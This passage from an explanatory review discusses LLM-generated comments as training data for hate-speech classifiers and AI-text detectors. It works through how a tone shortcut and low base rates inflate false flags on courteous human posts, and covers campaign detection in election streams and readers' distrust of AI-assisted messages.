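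The differences among the generated sets are small, but aspects seem to have helped more than mixing models, which alone didn't improve macro-F1. Using aspects required human comments on the same videos. For newer videos, the researchers had a language model suggest the aspects instead. The gap in variety between human and generated comments stayed about the same, but the researchers didn't repeat the emotion test.

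This experiment can't show whether generated comments are good enough for hate-speech detection, because the researchers had removed toxic comments from the human corpus. They therefore never tested BERT on the most abusive comments expressing anger or disgust, where a language model's tendency to avoid writing abuse should matter most.

Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence on hate speech. They varied the number of models and target groups but kept the amount of data fixed, training DeBERTa-v3, a newer relative of BERT, on 10,000 generated texts at a time.

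| Models that wrote the texts | Identity groups | Average F1 on four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 72.4 |
| 1 | 34 | 74.7 |
| 8 | 5 | 76.4 |

Adding models improved the detector by about 4 points without adding data. The paper's text gives somewhat different scores from its table, but the order is the same. Vajjala and Shimangaud also found that data from three models trained better classifiers than data from one. Their combined sets were three times as large, though, so some of that benefit may have come from the extra examples.

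### Testing on posts from elsewhere

A classifier can do well on held-out comments from its own dataset by learning that dataset's quirks, such as a forum's slang or its annotators' idea of what counts as hateful. A fairer test of generated training data uses human posts from several other sources. *PersonaHate* does this with three human benchmarks from Twitter, Gab, Reddit and YouTube, and also tests on the generated texts from *HateBench*.

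When trained only on generated text, DeBERTa-v3 had an F1 of 88.9 on *HateBench* and an average of 73.7 on the human benchmarks. Some of this 15-point gap arises because *HateBench* is easier. Llama 3.1 70B, prompted without extra training, scored 89.1 on *HateBench* and averaged 78.4 on the human benchmarks, a gap of 11 points. The remaining 4 or 5 points probably reflect DeBERTa's familiarity with generated text.

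DeBERTa still compares well with detectors trained on human posts. The strongest of these, a RoBERTa model trained on 13 hate-speech datasets, averaged 77.1 on the three human benchmarks. Nearly all of its lead over DeBERTa comes from one Twitter benchmark, where it scored 90.8 and DeBERTa scored 78.8. The two models scored almost the same on HateXplain, and DeBERTa was 2 points ahead on the third benchmark.

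Zhang and colleagues then trained four existing detectors further on the generated text and report that all four improved. However, their average includes *HateBench*, and recalculating it for the human benchmarks alone gives a different result.

| Detector | Reported change in F1, all four benchmarks | Change on the three human benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify, BERT version | +4.3 | +2.0 |
| Detoxify, RoBERTa version | +2.7 | +0.7 |
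| RoBERTa trained on adversarial human examples | +2.1 | 0.0 |
| RoBERTa trained on 13 datasets | +0.5 | −0.8 |

Much of the reported benefit was therefore better detection of generated hate speech, which is useful if bots post it but does little for moderating human posts. This seems to conflict with the emotion experiment, where adding generated comments improved results on human text. One possible reason is that these detectors were trained on the generated text last, which may have overwritten some of what they had learned from human posts. Training on a mixture of the two might avoid this.

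The benefit on human posts was much larger for a model with no specialised training in hate-speech detection. Llama 3.1 8B improved by 7.7 points on the human benchmarks, the same gain as across all four benchmarks. Generated text also helped with newer subjects, for which labelled human posts are scarce. Training on just 540 generated examples about subjects such as vaccines, the Capitol riot and the war in Ukraine raised the same model's F1 on a benchmark of these subjects from 61.0 to 76.7.

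## What happens when generated comments train detectors of AI-written text?

An authorship detector learns from examples written by people and by models. If the models' examples are calmer or friendlier, the detector can learn to treat courtesy as a sign of machine writing. It then flags courteous people's comments too often and misses hostile generated ones. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Researchers have shown that the two kinds of text differ in tone and that classifiers learn such differences, but that doesn't establish how much more often a detector flags a courteous person than a blunt one.

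### How tone becomes a shortcut

To build a detector, a developer collects human comments, has language models reply to the same posts, and labels each comment with its source. The developer then trains a classifier such as RoBERTa to predict the label and tests it on comments left out of training.

Readers' guesses would make poor labels. In *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments*, Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues (2024) showed 1,095 people two discussion threads with five replies each and asked them to pick out the replies by bots. They classified 42% of the posts correctly, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. The bots ran on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, which are all old models. The human writers were also playing assigned personas, which may have made them sound less like themselves.

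Having people and models answer the same posts controls for subject but not for tone. Suppose 60% of the generated comments and 40% of the human ones are courteous, and the rest are blunt. A detector that labeled every courteous comment as generated would be right 60% of the time on equal numbers of each. Its errors would all be courteous human comments or blunt generated ones. On a gardening forum where 80% of members' comments are courteous, it would wrongly flag 80% of what they wrote.

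Real detectors combine tone with many other features because sentiment alone is a weak clue to authorship, as it was for GPT-4o's election tweets. But in the computational Turing test, toxicity was among the most useful features for nearly every model. This is fairly direct evidence that a classifier can rely on tone, although it doesn't show whose comments the classifier gets wrong.

Some detectors, such as *DSIPA*, are designed to use tone. They measure how much a text's sentiment changes when a model rewrites it neutrally. If a person's writing is already neutral, its sentiment will change little, so this method could easily mistake it for AI-written text.

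Wu and colleagues found evidence for the general mechanism when their content classifiers picked up the peculiarities of the generated text they were trained on. The researchers could identify those classifiers even with text from a different model than the one that generated the training data, which suggests that models share some of these peculiarities. However, the experiments didn't test tone separately.

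*Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) presents a detector built for social media and finds that AI-generated texts there tend to be more objective and standardised, while human texts are more flexible and informal. This fits the shortcut, but describing posts that a detector has sorted can be circular. If a detector treated formality as a sign of AI, the posts it labelled "AI" would be formal no matter who had written them.

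### What a flag is worth

Even a detector with no bias about tone wrongly flags many human comments when generated ones are rare. If 5% of 100,000 comments are generated, a detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the human ones will flag 4,000 generated comments and 4,750 human ones.

| | Comments | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| Human | 95,000 | 4,750 |
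| Total | 100,000 | 8,750 |

Only 4,000 of the 8,750 flags are correct, so the detector's precision is about 46%. On a test set with equal numbers of human and generated comments, the same detector would have 87.5% accuracy and 94% precision. To reach 90% precision on the platform, it would have to wrongly flag fewer than 0.5% of human comments while still catching 80% of the generated ones.

If 40% of the human comments are courteous, the detector still wrongly flags 5% of the 57,000 blunt ones, or 2,850, but it may flag a larger share of the 38,000 courteous ones.

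| Courteous human comments flagged | False flags in total | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,750 | 46% |
| 10% | 6,650 | 38% |
| 20% | 10,450 | 28% |

In the last row, courteous people wrote 7,600 of the 10,450 wrongly flagged comments. A moderator who deleted everything the detector flagged would remove a fifth of the forum's courteous human comments but only a twentieth of its blunt ones, which would make the forum ruder.

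There can be a similar imbalance behind the 80% catch rate. Suppose 60% of the generated comments are courteous, and the detector catches 90% of those but only 65% of the blunt ones. It catches 80% overall, but out of 5,000 generated comments it misses 300 courteous ones and 700 blunt ones. For a platform worried about abusive bots, the missed blunt comments are the more serious errors.

### Looking for campaigns in election posts

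Many flags together can be strong evidence even when each one is weak. *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, *PLOS ONE*, 25 November 2026) uses this to look for "micro-campaigns", in which artificial messages are linked by time, topic or the accounts that post them. Grimme argues that judging each message separately ignores these links.

Grimme had GPT write messages, placed them in real streams of posts and compared several ways of detecting them. RoBERTa did best. Combining the detector's results by time window, user and topic revealed clear patterns in simulated campaigns. Grimme then applied the method to real posts from the 2024 US presidential election and found increasing amounts of AI-generated content, along with coordinated activity across users, time windows and emerging topics.

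Combining results across many posts helps because a campaign can push the number of flagged posts well above its usual range. If people write 1,000 posts in an hour and the detector wrongly flags 5% of them, we expect about 50 flags, and chance would rarely move that number by more than 14. A campaign that adds 100 generated posts, of which the detector catches 80, raises the total to about 130. The burst would be unmistakable, even though nobody could tell which of the flagged posts were generated. Grimme, Pohl and colleagues (2023) had already found in *Lost in Transformation* that unreliable classifiers can reveal a campaign if it spreads a large amount of artificial content at the same time.

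The calculation assumes that the detector's mistakes are independent, but a detector that relies on tone as a shortcut would make them in bursts. When a well-known politician dies, 400 people might post condolences within the hour. A detector that flags 20% of courteous posts would flag 80 of these, as many as in the campaign, and they would also match in topic and timing. Grouping the flags by user helps, because most mourners post once or twice while a campaign's accounts keep posting.

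The training messages also limit what we can conclude from the election results. GPT wrote the artificial ones, so success at finding them is weak evidence that the detector can find posts by other models. Their tone depends on what GPT was asked to write. If they were calmer than real election posts, the detector would miss many angry generated posts, which would lower the estimate of AI content in the election. It would also flag calm human posts, which would raise the estimate, and the two errors might not cancel out. In the worked example, with 20% of courteous human comments flagged, the detector would label 14.5% of comments as generated when the true share is 5%.

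The human half of the training data can also cause errors, because real social-media streams from recent years contain some generated posts. A detector trained with those posts labeled as human will tend to mistake similar posts for human writing.

A measured increase over time is more reliable than a measured level, because a constant error rate can't produce an increase. But error rates may change during an election. If the courteous share of human comments in the example fell from 40% to 20% as people got angrier, the reported share of generated comments would fall from 14.5% to 11.6% even if the real share stayed the same. If people became more courteous, the reported share would rise. Election posts seem more likely to have grown angrier as the vote approached, in which case a tone shortcut doesn't easily explain the rise that Grimme found. Coordinated human campaigning is a better alternative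 explanation, since volunteers who post the same polished slogans from many accounts could both set off the detector and look coordinated.

The study is therefore good evidence that combining weak flags can reveal artificial campaigns like those in its simulations. Its election estimates still need to be checked against data the simulations can't provide, such as confirmed AI-generated posts from the same months or flag rates on election posts from before 2022.

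### New models, new topics and fake news

Detectors usually do worse on text unlike their training data. Radivojevic and colleagues note that detectors trained on samples of human and generated text become less effective as language models improve. In the Reddit study of help-seeking, for example, detection worked poorly on GLM-5.2's comments. A change in tone between generations of models could explain part of this, but the test didn't separate tone from the other changes.

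*Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* warns that random test sets inflate the scores of bot detectors. It recommends training on an earlier election and testing on current discussion, or training on X and testing on Mastodon. It also recommends harder human examples, such as people who post as often as bots but don't coordinate with anyone. For comments, the equivalent is a person who writes as politely as a chat assistant.

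Fake-news detectors could learn a related shortcut, treating machine style as a sign of falsehood. If models wrote 80% of the false stories and 10% of the true ones in a training set, a detector that only recognised machine style would be 85% accurate on equal numbers of true and false stories from the same source. On stories from other sources, it would miss false stories written by people and flag accurate reports that a journalist had polished with a chatbot. The results of Wu and colleagues make this plausible, but they concern spam and news topics rather than truth and falsehood, so this particular error is inferred from the mechanism and not demonstrated.

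### Readers doubt kindness more than hostility

People may have a bias similar to the one expected of detectors. Dunn (2026) reports in *U-M study finds people trust AI hostility more than positivity* that University of Michigan researchers found people question the authenticity of positive AI-written messages more than negative ones. The headline overstates the finding, because a reader can believe an insult is sincere without trusting its content.

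One possible reason is that people value thanks and apologies as evidence of the sender's character, and a machine's help weakens that evidence. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) tested this idea with messages of thanks, apology, bragging and blame, some of them labelled as partly written with AI's help. The researchers predicted that the label would make senders seem less warm when they thanked or apologised, but not when they bragged or blamed someone. They concluded that readers treat labelled messages as weaker evidence of moral character.

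Lee (2026), in *AI로 쓴 사과문, 받는 사람은 왜 진심을 덜 느낄까*, describes experiments in China in which participants, mostly students, played teachers who received an apology (546 people) or a thank-you letter (561 people). Hints that AI had been involved made both seem less sincere, and clearer hints had a larger effect. The hints accounted for about 14% of the variation in sincerity ratings for apologies and 9% for thank-you letters, after setting aside variation due to other factors.

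Readers rarely suspect that AI wrote a message unless something prompts them to. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, found that people form overly positive impressions of senders from their messages, even though AI writing is widespread. According to Lee, 46% of their 647 participants had used AI to write a message in the previous two weeks. PsyPost's *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use in everyday messages* reports that people told nothing about who wrote a message judged the sender as favourably as those who knew a person had written it. Telling people that AI might have helped made only a modest difference, while confirming it made their impressions clearly worse.

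An older experiment, described in Popular Science's *Sounding like an AI chatbot may hurt your credibility*, separated the effect of AI help from the effect of suspecting it. Pairs of people discussed policy in a chat that offered suggested replies, and about one in seven messages sent was a suggestion. The suggestions made the language more positive and improved how partners rated each other, but people thought less of a partner they suspected of using them.

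Text can also seem less sincere without a label. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), readers saw two emotional posts, either in the original or after models had passed them along about a hundred times. For both the mild and the intense post, they rated the later version as less genuine, felt less connected to it and were less likely to expect it to stick with them. However, most comments go through far fewer steps, and readers may find a post less genuine without concluding that a machine wrote it.

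These findings make a detector's false flags more harmful. A flag hints that AI was involved, and a detector that relies on tone would put its false flags mostly on courteous comments, including sincere thanks and apologies, where that hint does the most damage. The doubt may also spread to other comments. In the experiments that Lee describes, participants who had first watched a 90-second video about AI in everyday conversation were more suspicious of a later message that contained no hint of AI.

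Radivojevic and colleagues discuss research showing that systems trained on people's guesses about who is a bot reproduce the mistakes in those guesses. If annotators are most likely to suspect cheerful comments, a detector trained on their labels would learn to treat cheerfulness as a sign of AI-written text, even if the human and generated comments were equally cheerful.

### Tests that expose the shortcut

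The most obvious remedy is to match the two halves of the data on tone, so that politeness no longer predicts the label. The developer scores every comment for sentiment and toxicity, then samples comments so that both halves have the same mix of scores. The developer should check the match against hand labels because, as with resampling, if the classifiers' errors differ between the halves, matching could create a difference in tone while appearing to remove one.

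Matching the test data is just as useful, but overall accuracy isn't enough. These are the flag rates for the invented detector in the worst case above:

| | Courteous | Blunt |
|---|---|---|
| Human comments flagged | 20% | 5% |
| Generated comments flagged | 90% | 65% |

With the original mix of tones and equal numbers of human and generated comments, the detector is 84.5% accurate. On the matched test, where half of each group is courteous, its accuracy is 82.5%. Accuracy drops by only two points even though the detector flags courteous human comments four times as often as blunt ones. This difference is visible in the four separate rates. A detector that used only courtesy would be easier to detect, because its accuracy on the matched test would fall to 50%.

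The rates also depend on the cut-off, so a fair comparison between detectors has to set it the same way for each. *TeleTwin* (2026), which simulates Telegram channels during a crisis, sets each detector's cut-off so that it finds 80% of the campaign's channels, then compares how often the detector wrongly flags ordinary channels with different political perspectives. A large difference would mean that the detector had learned to recognize politics instead of coordination. Comparing tones instead of political perspectives would test for the courtesy shortcut. This test would need many more examples than the simulation's 195 ordinary channels, because one or two flags can noticeably change the rate for a small group.

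Old comments make it easy to check how often a detector wrongly flags human writers. Thank-you notes, condolences and polite disagreements from before November 2022 are almost certainly human, so nearly every flag on them is an error. With 1,000 courteous and 1,000 blunt comments from the same forum, a gap between flag rates of 20% and 5% would be about ten times its standard error, and even 8% against 5% would probably be detectable. Matching the two groups on length and subject would rule out the simplest alternative explanations for a gap. Old comments can't show whether the detector misses hostile bots. To test that, the developer needs generated comments that are known to be hostile, from models that the detector hasn't seen.
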